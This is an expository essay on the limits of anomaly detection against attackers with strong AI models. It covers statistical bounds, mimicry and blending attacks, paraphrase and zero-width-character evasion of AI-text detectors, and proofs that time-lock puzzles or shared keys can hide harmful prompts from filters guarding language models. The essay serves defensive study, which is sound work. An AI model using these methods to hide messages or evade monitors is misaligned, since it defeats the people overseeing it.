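# Whether anomaly detection can defend against attackers who have access to the strongest models

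## What anomaly detection is and what the question assumes

Anomaly detection is a family of methods for finding events that do not fit a system's usual pattern. Banks use it to find stolen cards, factories to find failing machines, and security teams to find intruders in computer networks. An anomaly detector works from a description of ordinary behaviour and raises an alert when something departs far enough from it. The method is attractive because it needs no description of the attack, so it might catch one that nobody has seen before.

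Anomaly detection relies on attackers behaving differently from the people and programs that belong on the system. For most of the field's history, attackers were human, had limited time and knew little about the particular detector they faced. An attacker today may have a model at least as capable as any the defender runs, and can use it to disguise an attack, study the detector, or carry out the whole intrusion without a human operator. Whether detection still works depends on the part of the detector in question and on exactly what the attacker has access to.

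### From logs to alerts

Dorothy Denning gave the field its general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesised that someone who breaks into a computer has to use it abnormally, so a system could detect the intruder from audit records, the log entries that an operating system writes when a user logs in, opens a file or runs a program. Her system keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, compares every new record with the matching profile, updates the profile where necessary and reports the records that do not fit. The design does not depend on the platform, the weakness that the intruder exploits or the type of intrusion.

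Present-day detectors are much larger but have the same parts. A detector reads telemetry, which consists of logs and measurements, and uses past telemetry to build a baseline, its picture of normal behaviour. It then gives each new event a score that grows with the event's distance from the baseline, and raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. An analyst triages the alerts, deciding which to investigate and which to close.

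One of the simpler statistical measures in Denning's paper compares a day's count, such as the number of files an employee opens, with its past mean m and standard deviation s. A day with x files scores |x − m| / s, and the detector raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold k. Suppose the mean is 40, the standard deviation is 10 and k is 4. An intruder who uses the employee's password to open 900 files in one day scores 86 and triggers an alert. A second intruder, who opens 20 files a day on top of the employee's usual 40, scores 2 and triggers none. This is mimicry, carrying out an attack through actions that the baseline counts as normal. The detector still slows the second intruder, who needs 45 days to open as many files as the first did in one.

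If the defender doesn't know how the employee's daily counts are distributed, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most 1/k² of harmless days will cross the threshold, which is 6.25% for k = 4. If the defender knows that the counts follow a normal distribution, the share is about 1 in 16,000. The difference comes entirely from what the defender knows about rare but innocent behaviour.

Two rates describe a detector's performance. The detection rate is the share of malicious events that raise an alert, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that do. Raising the alert threshold lowers both rates. A detector that raises an alert on everything has a perfect detection rate but is useless, so one rate means little without the other. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), a review of published intrusion-detection experiments,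 notes that a lower false-positive rate can accompany either better detection or more missed attacks, and that a comparison needs both rates from the same detector, decision rule and test set.

Legitimate and malicious behaviour overlap, so a detector will make some errors whatever its threshold. Helman and Liepins (1993) proved in *Statistical foundations of audit trail analysis for the detection of computer misuse* that the difference between the distributions of legitimate and malicious activity limits how accurate any detector can be. Total variation distance is one measure of that difference.

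### How signatures differ

The main alternative to anomaly detection is signature detection, in which the defender writes down in advance a pattern that marks an attack, such as the sequence of system calls a known exploit makes, and searches the telemetry for matches. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) compared the two approaches and noted that signatures find known attacks quickly but have difficulty with unknown ones. In an evaluation that Lincoln Laboratory ran for the US defence research agency DARPA, the detection rates of signature systems fell sharply on attacks that were new to them. More general signatures catch more variations of an attack but also raise more false alarms. Axelsson also remarked that once a vendor sells a detector, it cannot keep the signatures from would-be intruders, and the abler ones will vary their technique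 until no signature matches.

Anomaly detection avoids part of this last difficulty because its baseline comes from the defender's own network rather than from a vendor. But if the detector keeps learning, an attacker can gradually train it to treat his activity as normal, an abuse Axelsson also listed. As early as 1988, researchers proposed running signatures and anomaly detection together.

### The base-rate problem

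An analyst who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be real. The two rates do not settle this. The answer depends as well on the base rate, the share of all events that are malicious, and on most systems the base rate is tiny. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. Bayes' theorem then gives:

share of alerts that are true = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

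Consider a network that logs 1,000,000 events a day, 10 of them malicious, and a detector with a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises about 10 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so that roughly one alert in a thousand is real. Holding the detection rate at 99% and lowering the false-positive rate gives the following:

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
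|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 91% |

The false-positive rate therefore has to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for half the alerts to be true. If Chebyshev's bound is the only guarantee, the file counter described above would need a threshold of 316 standard deviations to be sure of reaching that rate. It would then miss even the intruder with 900 files in a day.

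Axelsson considered a small installation with 1,000,000 audit records a day and two intrusions that touch about ten records each, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alerts are true if the detector catches every intrusion, and 58% are still true if the detection rate drops to 70%. How far an analyst can trust an alert therefore depends far more on the false-positive rate than on the detection rate. Axelsson assumed that a security officer could tolerate about one false alarm for each true one. He had no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people would stop trusting the alarm well before that point. The anomaly detectors for which he could find published results had false-positive rates at least ten times too high.

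This arithmetic favours the attacker, however clever he is. Harmless events are so numerous that the defender has to set a strict threshold for raising an alert. An attacker can therefore look quite unusual and still escape detection, as long as he looks less strange than the strangest few harmless events of the day.

An intrusion usually consists of more than one event, which helps the defender. If each of ten malicious events has only a 30% chance of raising an alert, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one alert is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A defender can then accept a poor detection rate per event. But the independence assumption is weak, because the events of one attack come from the same person or program using the same methods, and a disguise that works once will probably work again.

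*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measures how a limit on false positives affects each detection technique. It used ten 36-hour runs of a simulated environment with 35 log sources, about 620,000 events, 52 attack cases and a similar number of harmless cases made to resemble attacks. Signatures found 73% of the attacks but produced 4,640 false positives a day. Under a limit of 10 a day, each single technique lost most of its detections. Signatures found nothing and behaviour baselines found 7%. The best result under that limit, 49%, came from a method that combined the signals of several detectors and gave more weight to rare ones. The best technique also depended on the target. A model of the order of events worked best on human users, while signatures did best on attacks against running software containers, which make very distinctive system calls.

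### Why learned detectors disappoint outside the laboratory

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why hardly anybody ran learned anomaly detectors on real networks, even though researchers had published a great many. Machine learning had already succeeded in product recommendation, spam filtering and character recognition. They argued that learning algorithms are good at recognising things similar to their training examples, whereas an anomaly detector has to find things that are different. It trains on normal traffic and treats anything else as suspect, which is only sound if the training data cover everything normal. Sommer and Paxson called this the closed-world assumption. Real networks constantly violate it, because traffic varies a great deal from hour to hour and from site to site, and employees install new software and work odd hours.

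Another of their reasons is the cost of errors. A bad book recommendation costs a shop almost nothing, whereas a false alarm takes an analyst's time and a missed attack can be very expensive. The detector also reports only that an event is unusual, and the analyst has to find out whether it is harmful, a problem they called the semantic gap. A night-time backup and a night-time data theft may look alike in the telemetry. Detectors are also hard to test properly because organisations do not publish recordings of their traffic.

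*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) still repeats both the closed-world objection and Axelsson's base-rate argument as reasons to look for a different kind of detector. Recent results also show how much a false-positive rate can depend on the test. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026), which describes an open-source detector, reports a rate of 0.017% on a recording of botnet traffic and 6.61% for its fast first-stage detector on another recording. The two figures come from slightly different configurations, so the traffic explains only part of the difference. On a network with a million harmless events a day, these rates would produce 170 and 66,100 false alerts a day, respectively.

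A test set with a large share of attacks can hide the base-rate problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) audits detectors that watch AI agents (language models that act through software tools) for signs that an attacker has taken them over. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16.5% of the cases in one mixed test set and 81.2% in another, with several sets nearer to half. If a detector has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, 99% of its alerts are correct when half the cases are attacks, but only 0.1% are correct when 10 in a million cases are attacks. The audit found only one study that had tried an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack using knowledge of the detector or feedback from it.

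Sommer and Paxson were fairly relaxed about adaptive attackers. They agreed that evasion separates intrusion detection from other uses of machine learning, but thought it mattered less in practice than one might expect. Exploiting a learned detector's peculiarities took considerable effort and expertise, they reasoned, and most attackers looked for whichever machines were easiest to break into, not for a particular victim. This was a reasonable view in 2010 of how much work attacks required. But a capable model readily supplies the effort and expertise, so an attacker who has one can single out an ordinary company.

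### What AI safety researchers hoped for

The research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a wider use for anomaly detection in AI safety. It compared future AI systems to nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, whose operators depend on early warnings. It called for detectors that would warn human operators of hazards and flag malicious uses of AI, including cyberattacks and work on novel weapons. When a detector raised an alarm, the system could switch to a cautious fallback policy and refer the case to a person. The paper considered anomaly detection particularly useful against misuse because malicious users have an incentive to try new strategies, since defenders can recognise and block familiar ones more easily. It asked for a high detection rate with few false alarms, and warned that detection could become especially hard once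 malicious actors used machine learning to evade it.

Most of the research behind the agenda used "anomaly" in a slightly different sense, to mean a single unusual input to a model, such as a photograph of an object that appears nowhere in the training data. The results were modest. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that detectors for large-scale images still could not reliably recognise random noise as anomalous. In *Unsolved ML safety problems*, a short summary of the agenda, Hendrycks (2021) conceded that detectors built on deep learning were "not highly reliable".

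A year later, Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, extended the hope to AI systems that act against their operators. They hoped a successful detector would find rogue AI systems with substantial lead time, serve as a tripwire around systems not yet considered safe, and catch malicious use by humans or AIs. They gave the field their top rating for importance and a middling one for tractability.

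Woodside and Hendrycks listed several criticisms of anomaly detection. Detection may come too late, when nobody can stop the system any longer. It protects against a hazard without removing it. Better detectors would also make a totalitarian state easier to run. One critic argued that the problem will solve itself because more intelligent models will spot anomalies easily. Woodside and Hendrycks doubted that even a superintelligence could notice every malicious actor with a novel strategy, and they observed that perfect accuracy on ordinary tasks would not come close to solving anomaly detection, even without an adversary. If they are right, a stronger model is not automatically a better detector, so a defender cannot count on becoming safe by buying the best model. The last criticism was that researchers were paying only slight attention to adversarial anomaly detection. Few people were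 therefore testing detectors against intelligent opponents, although the main research agendas asked for a defence against them.

### Four kinds of access

"Access to the strongest models" can mean four things, and each takes a different advantage away from the defender.

Sometimes the attacker has the detector's own model. This can easily happen when the defender builds on an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public so that anyone can run and alter it. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) notes that the most widely used guard models, which screen the inputs and outputs of other language models, are available from public repositories. An attacker who has the model knows the scoring rule and can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to an input will lower its score. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports an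 attack on the paper's own detector of unsafe inputs, made with full access to the language model that the detector guarded. The attack succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests to one model and 94% for another, and the detector flagged none of them, although the attack aimed only to stop the guarded model from refusing and not to lower the anomaly score. These figures do not carry over directly to network intrusions, whose steps are harder to rewrite freely than chatbot prompts, but they show that a fixed and known rule may offer little protection.

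An attacker with a stronger general model may know nothing about the detector, but he can write new attack code, find weaknesses and plan a quieter route better than the defender's staff and tools can foresee. The defender then loses the lead in skill that Sommer and Paxson could still rely on. He keeps his advantage in local knowledge, at least at first, because general ability doesn't reveal how many files a certain accountant opens on a Tuesday. The attacker has to find that out by observation.

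An attacker who can run a copy of the detector offline can try thousands of variations in private and send only the one that passes. On a live network he can make few experiments, because every failed attempt leaves telemetry and may raise an alert. He does not need to understand the detector's parameters, since a commercial product on a test bench is enough. But having a public model does not give him a copy of the detector if the defender combines that model with a private baseline and threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that a system may be possible to defend in practice if attackers can only query it, and only a limited number of times. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring* goes further and assumes an attacker who cannot query the detector at all and lacks a secret key, but who knows the base model and the monitoring method and has unlimited computing power for simulations. A private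 baseline partly serves as such a key, but an intruder who is already in the network can learn some of it by watching what is normal there.

Finally, the attacker may itself be an autonomous AI agent, as in the intrusion at the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026. Human intruders sleep, read slowly and can attend to only a few targets at once, which gives analysts time to work through their alerts. An agent leaves them less time because it does not have to pause and its operator can run many copies. But it may also leave traces that no human would. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) examines this possibility using a decoy machine that no legitimate user has reason to touch. The defender cannot see the agent's internal state, messages or tool calls, and has to infer from the decoy's telemetry which language model is at work and which software connects that model to its tools.

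## How closely an attacker can imitate normal behaviour

Traces that no human would leave help a defender because they distinguish an attacker from legitimate users and programs. The more closely the attacker imitates those users and programs, the less there is for a detector to find. A short calculation shows how much less, and the result is the same whether the detector is a simple counter or the most capable model a defender could buy.

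### The limit on every detector

Let P be the distribution of events when only legitimate users and programs are at work, and Q the distribution of the attacker's events. However complicated a detector is inside, it ends up raising an alert on some events and staying silent on the rest. Call the set of events that trigger an alert A. The false-positive rate f is the probability of A under P, and the detection rate d is the probability of A under Q, so

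d − f = Q(A) − P(A).

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of events. No choice of A can exceed it, and therefore

d ≤ f + TV(P, Q).

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues prove this bound for human and machine-written text in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), but their proof doesn't depend on the events being text. They also show that a detector reaches the bound if it raises an alert whenever an event is at least as probable under Q as under P.

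Suppose an accountant's actions consist of opening invoices (70%), sending messages (29%) and opening payroll files (1%). For an intruder using the account, the shares are 60%, 29% and 11%, so the total variation distance is 0.1. A detector that raises an alert whenever a payroll file is opened has a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 11%, the most the bound allows (the false-positive rate plus the total variation distance). But attacks are so rare that a 1% false-positive rate is far too high. If the defender raises an alert on only one in a hundred payroll openings, chosen at random, the false-positive rate falls to 0.01% and the detection rate to 0.11%. The bound would still permit a detection rate of about 10%, so under a strict threshold the best achievable rate may be far below the bound.

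A real anomaly detector does worse than this ideal one because it has no access to Q. It has an estimate of P, which gives how rare an event is among legitimate users but not how common it is among attackers. A stronger model may bring the defender closer to the bound, though never past it, by estimating P from less data and Q more accurately.

If the attacker imitates normal behaviour perfectly, P and Q are identical and the detection rate cannot exceed the false-positive rate, so the detector does no better than raising alerts at random. At the other extreme, the attacker's goal may require an action that legitimate users never perform. A detector that raises an alert only on this action has no false positives and catches every successful attack, however skilled the attacker is.

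This second result holds only if the action is truly absent from normal behaviour and the telemetry records it. The defender knows only that the action is absent from the training data, and the detector can compare only what is logged. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) gives examples of gaps in the telemetry from monitors that read system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. Almost all such monitors at the time ignored the details of a call, so opening a shared program library to read it looked the same as opening the password file to change it. Some harm needs no system calls at all, such as a hijacked mail program silently changing "is" to "isn't" in every third message from the company's chief executive.

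### What repeated observation adds

The bound is much more favourable to the defender when he can judge many events together. Suppose he has n events from one account, and either the accountant produced all of them or the intruder did. If the distance between P and Q is δ, some set of events is δ more probable under Q than under P. In the example, this set is the opening of payroll files, which has probability p = 1% under P and p + δ = 11% under Q. The defender counts how many of the n events belong to the set and raises an alert if their share exceeds the midpoint, p + δ/2.

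He makes a mistake only if the observed share strays from its expected value by at least δ/2. For independent events, Chernoff's inequality limits the probability of either mistake to exp(−nδ²/2). It follows that

TV(Pⁿ, Qⁿ) ≥ 1 − 2exp(−nδ²/2),

where Pⁿ and Qⁿ are the distributions of n independent events. At δ = 0.1 a single event gives the defender a lead of at most 10 percentage points over guessing. With 1,000 events the distance is at least 0.987. The same inequality shows that about 2,300 events are enough to guarantee a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. That rate now applies to a batch of 2,300 events, so a network with a million events a day would have one false alarm in about 230 days.

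The number of events required grows with 1/δ², so an attacker who halves δ, his distance from normal behaviour, forces the defender to collect four times as many. Dependence between events increases the number further. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to grouped samples, where the number of extra samples required increases with group size and with the strength of the dependence within groups.

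### The square-root law

When an intruder shares an account with its owner, only a fraction r of the events on the account are his. The distance from normal then shrinks from δ to rδ, and the exponent in the bound becomes nr²δ²/2. To keep that exponent constant as n grows, he has to reduce r in proportion to 1/√n, so the number of events he can hide, rn, grows only in proportion to √n.

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) studies a precise version of this problem, in which a sender wants to reach a receiver over a noisy channel while a warden listens for any sign of transmission. In n uses of the channel, the sender can transmit a number of bits proportional to √n while the warden does hardly better than guessing. If the sender tries to transmit more, then as n grows, either the warden becomes certain to notice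 or the receiver can no longer decode the message without errors.

For an intruder, imagine an account with 100 legitimate actions a day on average, occurring independently of one another. Over n days the total is about 100n, with a standard deviation of 10√n. If the intruder's additions stay within one standard deviation of the total, he can hide the following:

| Days | Legitimate actions | Actions he can hide | Hidden actions a day |
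|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 200 | 0.5 |

An attacker who takes four times as long can do twice the harm at the same risk of detection. Adding only one standard deviation to the total is cautious, because even the best test of the total then has a detection rate at most 38 percentage points above its false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it would catch this attacker about once in 1,800 attempts. If he accepts a 10% risk of discovery at that threshold, he can hide about 300 actions in 100 days.

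The law also applies to the patient file thief, whose 20 extra files a day escaped a detector that judged each day separately. The defender could catch him without a better model by keeping a running total. If the daily counts are independent, his score after t days would be 2√t, so he would cross the threshold of 4 on the fifth day, after taking 100 files instead of 900.

The assumptions matter, especially the assumption that the defender knows the normal rate. If his estimate is wrong by one action a day, the error adds up to 400 actions in 400 days, twice the standard deviation of the total. An intruder can then add one action a day indefinitely, because the defender can't distinguish the extra actions from an error in his estimate. This weakness is realistic because people change jobs and projects. The intruder also needs to know how much the account's activity varies before he can exploit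 that variation. Bash and colleagues likewise find that the sender can use the full √n allowance if he knows a lower limit on the warden's noise.

The calculation also assumes that the hidden actions are of the same kind as the background activity. If the intruder needs payroll files, which the accountant opens about once a day, the relevant total over 100 days is 100 openings with a standard deviation of 10, so the intruder can hide 10 openings rather than 100.

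The square-root law can fail altogether if the intruder replaces legitimate actions instead of adding to them. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) proves the law for channels with a finite set of signals, if no mixture of the signals other than silence looks like silence to the observer. Without that condition, a sender may be able to reproduce silence exactly while transmitting. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019), an overview of the field, describes another exception, in which a sender who uses the timing of items in a queue can keep up a constant hidden rate if the secret key is large enough. Even to achieve the square-root rate, the sender and receiver normally need to share a secret beforehand. An intruder who deletes files has no receiver and needs no such secret, so the law is a guide to intrusions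 but is not proved for them.

### Mimicry in practice

Wagner and Soto tested mimicry against pH, a monitor for Linux programs. During training, monitors of this type record every window of six consecutive system calls that a program makes. They later count each window missing from that record as a mismatch, and pH slows the program down as mismatches accumulate. In Wagner and Soto's formulation, mimicry is possible exactly when at least one sequence of calls achieves the attacker's goal and is accepted by the monitor.

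The second set is larger than it seems, because an attacker can pad a sequence with calls that have no effect. For example, a request to open a file that doesn't exist fails, but a monitor that ignores the result treats it like any other request. Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call could serve as padding. Their program took less than a second to search for an overlap between the two sets.

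Wagner and Soto began with a published attack on a file-transfer server. The attack made 15 system calls and gave the intruder an interactive command shell. Their program found no version that the monitor would accept, even with padding, because three of the calls never occurred in the server's normal operation. They then noticed that, instead of opening a shell, the attack could add an account with full privileges to the password file, using only calls that the baseline already contained. After a few hours they had a sequence with no mismatches, in which eight working calls were scattered among more than a hundred that did nothing.

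Wagner and Soto checked the sequence against the learned baseline but never built the modified attack or ran it against a protected machine. They used one attack, one server program and one monitor, and did not measure how well an outsider could predict a particular machine's baseline. But the case shows how easily a defender can misjudge what an attacker's goal requires, since the original method needed actions absent from P even though the goal did not.

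*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) applied the same idea to network traffic. The target was PAYL, a detector that learns how often each byte value, or each pair of neighbouring bytes, occurs in normal packets of a given length. Attack code stands out because many of its bytes are not printable characters, while web requests are mostly text. The blending attack replaces each byte of the code with one that is common in normal traffic, then pads the packet so that its byte frequencies match those of normal packets. A small decoder in the packet reverses the substitution on the victim's machine.

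Fogla and colleagues trained PAYL on 14 days of web traffic to their university department, more than four million packets, and gave the attacker traffic from another day. The attacker's estimate of the baseline stabilised after 8 to 40 packets. The blended packets passed at thresholds that had caught every attack disguised with an older tool, which only added padding. When PAYL flagged one harmless packet in 10,000, a single packet of 1,460 bytes could carry the attack unnoticed. Even when a lower threshold made PAYL flag one in ten, the attacker could get through by spreading the attack over five packets of 730 bytes. Spreading makes each packet less unusual but gives the defender more packets to judge together. PAYL didn't benefit from the extra packets because it scored each one separately.

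To create such a disguise, an attacker needs an encoding key whose output the detector accepts. Fogla and Lee (2006) proved in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems* that finding this key is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The problem is hard because one key has to suit the whole packet, and a change that improves one part may make another worse.

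The hardness proof is of limited help to the defender because it concerns the worst case, and the attacker needs only one key that is good enough. Fogla and Lee translated the task into standard optimisation problems that have good solvers. They also described a simple search that starts with a random key, repeatedly changes one entry to whatever brings the packet closest to the baseline, and starts again from a different key when it gets stuck. Against PAYL, their automatically generated attacks matched the baseline at least as well as those from the earlier method, which was designed for that detector. Deciding whether any successful blend exists is also a hard problem, so the defender can't easily prove that his detector is safe.

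### What a stronger model makes cheaper

An attacker who wants to imitate normal behaviour has to learn P and then find a way to reach his goal within it. P is easy to learn for standard software. Wagner and Soto suggested examining several machines with the same programs and settings and keeping only the behaviour common to all of them. A capable model can do this on the attacker's own machines without alerting the victim.

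An attacker still has to observe a particular person to learn their habits. Even the best model needs roughly 1/δ² observations to estimate, to within δ, how often the accountant opens payroll files. The same scaling applies to the defender's search for the intruder. A defender with three years of telemetry therefore has an advantage over an attacker who has watched for a week. An attacker who stole the logs for those three years would remove that advantage.

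The defender can also try to keep secret which traffic features he measures. Fogla and colleagues proposed counting pairs of bytes a random distance apart, so that an attacker would have to guess the distance before he could match the frequencies. Their preliminary results were promising. However, this works only because the blended packet matches only the features the attacker knows about. A packet that resembled a real web request in every respect would pass whatever distance the defender chose. Language models are good at producing complete, plausible requests, so secret features probably offer less protection against an attacker who uses one.

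A stronger model seems likely to help an attacker most with planning inside P. The decisive step in Wagner and Soto's attack was noticing that the intruder did not need a shell. It took two experts a few hours with a search tool. A model that can make such substitutions will try many more of them, so a defender should be slower to conclude that a goal requires an abnormal action just because every known attack has used one.

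An attacker cannot plan around some requirements because they are part of the goal itself. Suppose an account sends out 100 megabytes a day with a standard deviation of 20, and an intruder wants to copy a 2,000-megabyte database through it to a destination that looks ordinary. If he keeps the extra traffic within one standard deviation of the running total, he needs 10,000 days, or about 27 years. A signing key of a few kilobytes would be far smaller than the normal variation in a single day's traffic, and the thief might do far more damage with it.

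The intruder can save time by using more accounts. With 1,000 similar accounts, and the same limit on their combined total, he could extract the database in 10 days, because the law depends on the number of observations, not the time they span. Copies of an AI agent could each imitate the normal behaviour of one account. But the intruder would first have to take over all those accounts, and each takeover gives the defender another chance to notice him.

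### Machine-written text as a test

Researchers have argued over these limits most openly for text, where P is human writing and Q is the output of a language model. Text favours the imitator, because language models learn from human writing and a fake review needs only words that people already use. If better models make detection impossible anywhere, they should do so for text.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argued that the problem becomes harder as models improve. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. AUROC is also the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate. Since the detection rate can exceed neither f + TV nor 1, adding up this limit over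 all values of f gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

When the distance between two distributions of text is 0.1, the best possible detector has an AUROC of 0.595. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledged that this distance is difficult to measure, but their simulations and estimates suggested that it can shrink as models improve.

They also attacked existing detectors by having a second model paraphrase the machine's text, sometimes several times. One target was a watermark, a scheme in which the model favours words from a secret list and the detector counts them. On passages of about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), paraphrasing cut the watermark's detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The quality of the text fell only slightly, and human raters gave 89% of the paraphrases high marks for grammar and quality. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated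 Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the dispute, explains that a watermark detector facing such attacks must either miss more watermarked text or flag more human writing.

In one of the results, however, paraphrasing fooled the detectors without making the machine's text indistinguishable from human writing. For detectors that need no training, AUROC fell from 96.5% to 25.2% after paraphrasing. That is well below guessing, so the paraphrased text usually scored as more human than the human text. Reversing the detectors' scores would have given an AUROC of 74.8%, so by the formula above, the distributions of paraphrased and human text must have been at least 0.29 apart.

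Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the pessimistic conclusion assumes a detector judges one text at a time. A social media account publishes many posts, so the repeated-observation bound applies to them. At a distance of 0.1, a thousand independent posts are enough for an AUROC above 0.99. In one of their experiments, judging two passages together instead of one raised a simple classifier's AUROC from 73% to 97%. In other experiments, existing detectors improved from about 50% to 90% as the text grew longer. Paraphrasing lowered the results by roughly 15%, but they still improved with length.

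They also estimated, less convincingly, that the AUROC of the best possible detector rises from 58% to 97% when it considers sequences of six words instead of single words. They used only 500 passages of each kind, and most six-word sequences would not recur in another 500 passages even if people had written both sets.

The two sides' mathematical results are compatible, but they disagree about whether enough samples will be available as the distance shrinks. If a new generation of models reduced the distance from 0.1 to 0.01, a detector would need a hundred thousand posts instead of a thousand. A teacher with one student essay cannot collect more samples, and the operator of a bot network can limit each account to a few posts. Intruders can use the same tactic, because the defender has to know which events belong together before he can combine the evidence from them.

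Evidence from 2026 suggests that machine text is still distinguishable but that detectors make poor use of the differences. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors and altered human texts as well as machine-written ones. After paraphrasing with DIPPER, one of the programs that Sadasivan and colleagues had used, five of the detectors separated human from machine texts better, as measured by AUROC. The proposed explanation is that a paraphraser adds its own signature to the text without removing the original model's. Yet with the alert threshold unchanged, these five detectors caught fewer machine texts than before. For one of them, Binoculars, AUROC rose by 0.081 while the detection rate fell from 74% to 68%.

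Simple changes to characters did the most damage. Inserting zero-width characters, which readers cannot see, lowered one detector's AUROC by 0.705 and its detection rate to zero. This imitates normal writing poorly, since such characters are rare in ordinary prose and a simple filter could find or remove them, but it worked because the detector had learned nothing about them. No single attack harmed all nine detectors, and swapping letters for lookalikes improved one detector's performance in one configuration and greatly reduced it in another. An attacker therefore gains a great deal from finding out which detector is in use.

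## What can be proved when the detector is weaker than the attacker

A short program can find zero-width characters, but cryptographers can create differences that no program can find in a reasonable time. The total variation bound is for the best possible set of events to raise an alert on, however much computation it takes to decide whether an event is in that set. If that takes too much computation, a real detector may do no better than guessing even when P and Q hardly overlap.

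### Different distributions that look the same

Suppose every harmless event is a string of 256 random bits. The attacker takes 128 random bits, called the seed, and stretches them to 256 with a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output should pass for random. He can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the total variation distance is almost exactly 1. A detector with unlimited time could try every seed and raise an alert if any produced the observed string. At a billion billion seeds a second, the search would take about ten trillion years.

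Cryptographers call such distributions computationally indistinguishable. The definition uses two sequences of distributions, Pₙ and Qₙ, where n measures size, such as the length of the seed. The sequences are computationally indistinguishable if, for every detector that runs in time polynomial in n, the gap |d − f| between its detection rate d and its false-positive rate f is negligible. This means that, for every polynomial p, the gap is smaller than 1/p(n) once n is large enough.

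Collecting more events helps the defender little here, although it helped greatly against a statistical imitation. If both distributions are easy to sample from, judging m independent events together gives an efficient detector at most m times the advantage over guessing that efficient detectors can achieve on one event. If the advantage on one event is negligible, it is still negligible when multiplied by a million.

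All of these results depend on unproved assumptions. The mildest is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern encryption also depends on this assumption, so a defender can hardly hope that it is false. Unlike Fogla and Lee's hardness proof, it concerns typical cases, so a key picked at random should almost always give a hard problem. But a theorem based on typical-case hardness may still apply only to peculiar models or tasks.

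### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Companies often use a small, cheap model to screen requests to a large one. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask whether such a filter can always succeed. The filter may learn from the large model's answers but cannot use its internals, and it must let almost all harmless prompts through.

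The paper's main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that the sender can seal quickly but that nobody else can open without a large, fixed number of computing steps, however many processors they use. Under this assumption, for any source of harmless prompts with enough variety, there is a second source, about as fast, and a language model that the second source's prompts can induce to produce harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

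The proof relies on the random choices a program makes among plausible next words when it writes text. The attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that takes time to solve, and uses the puzzle to make these choices. Because the puzzle looks random, the prompt reads like any other. The model recovers the puzzle from the words, spends the time needed to solve it and carries out the request. A filter that runs for less time than this cannot detect the hidden request.

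The theorem covers every sufficiently varied kind of harmless traffic, so the defender can't escape it by choosing a better baseline. But it proves only that a fast filter can't guard some models, and Ball and colleagues concede that their model, which searches its prompts for puzzles, may be contrived. The theorem doesn't show that the models people actually use respond to instructions a fast filter can't recognise. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses tend to become real, and cite a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that looked artificial until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. The warning is fair, but one example doesn't show how often this happens.

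If the model cooperates with the attacker, the filter fails even when it is more powerful than the attacker. If the model and attacker share a secret key and one-way functions exist, the attacker can hide harmful prompts from every polynomial-time filter. If public-key encryption exists, the attacker can do the same with a public key that the filter also knows. For a single prompt and a shared secret key, the proof needs no unproved assumption, because a perfectly encrypted message is truly random. This is the case from the last section in which P and Q are identical.

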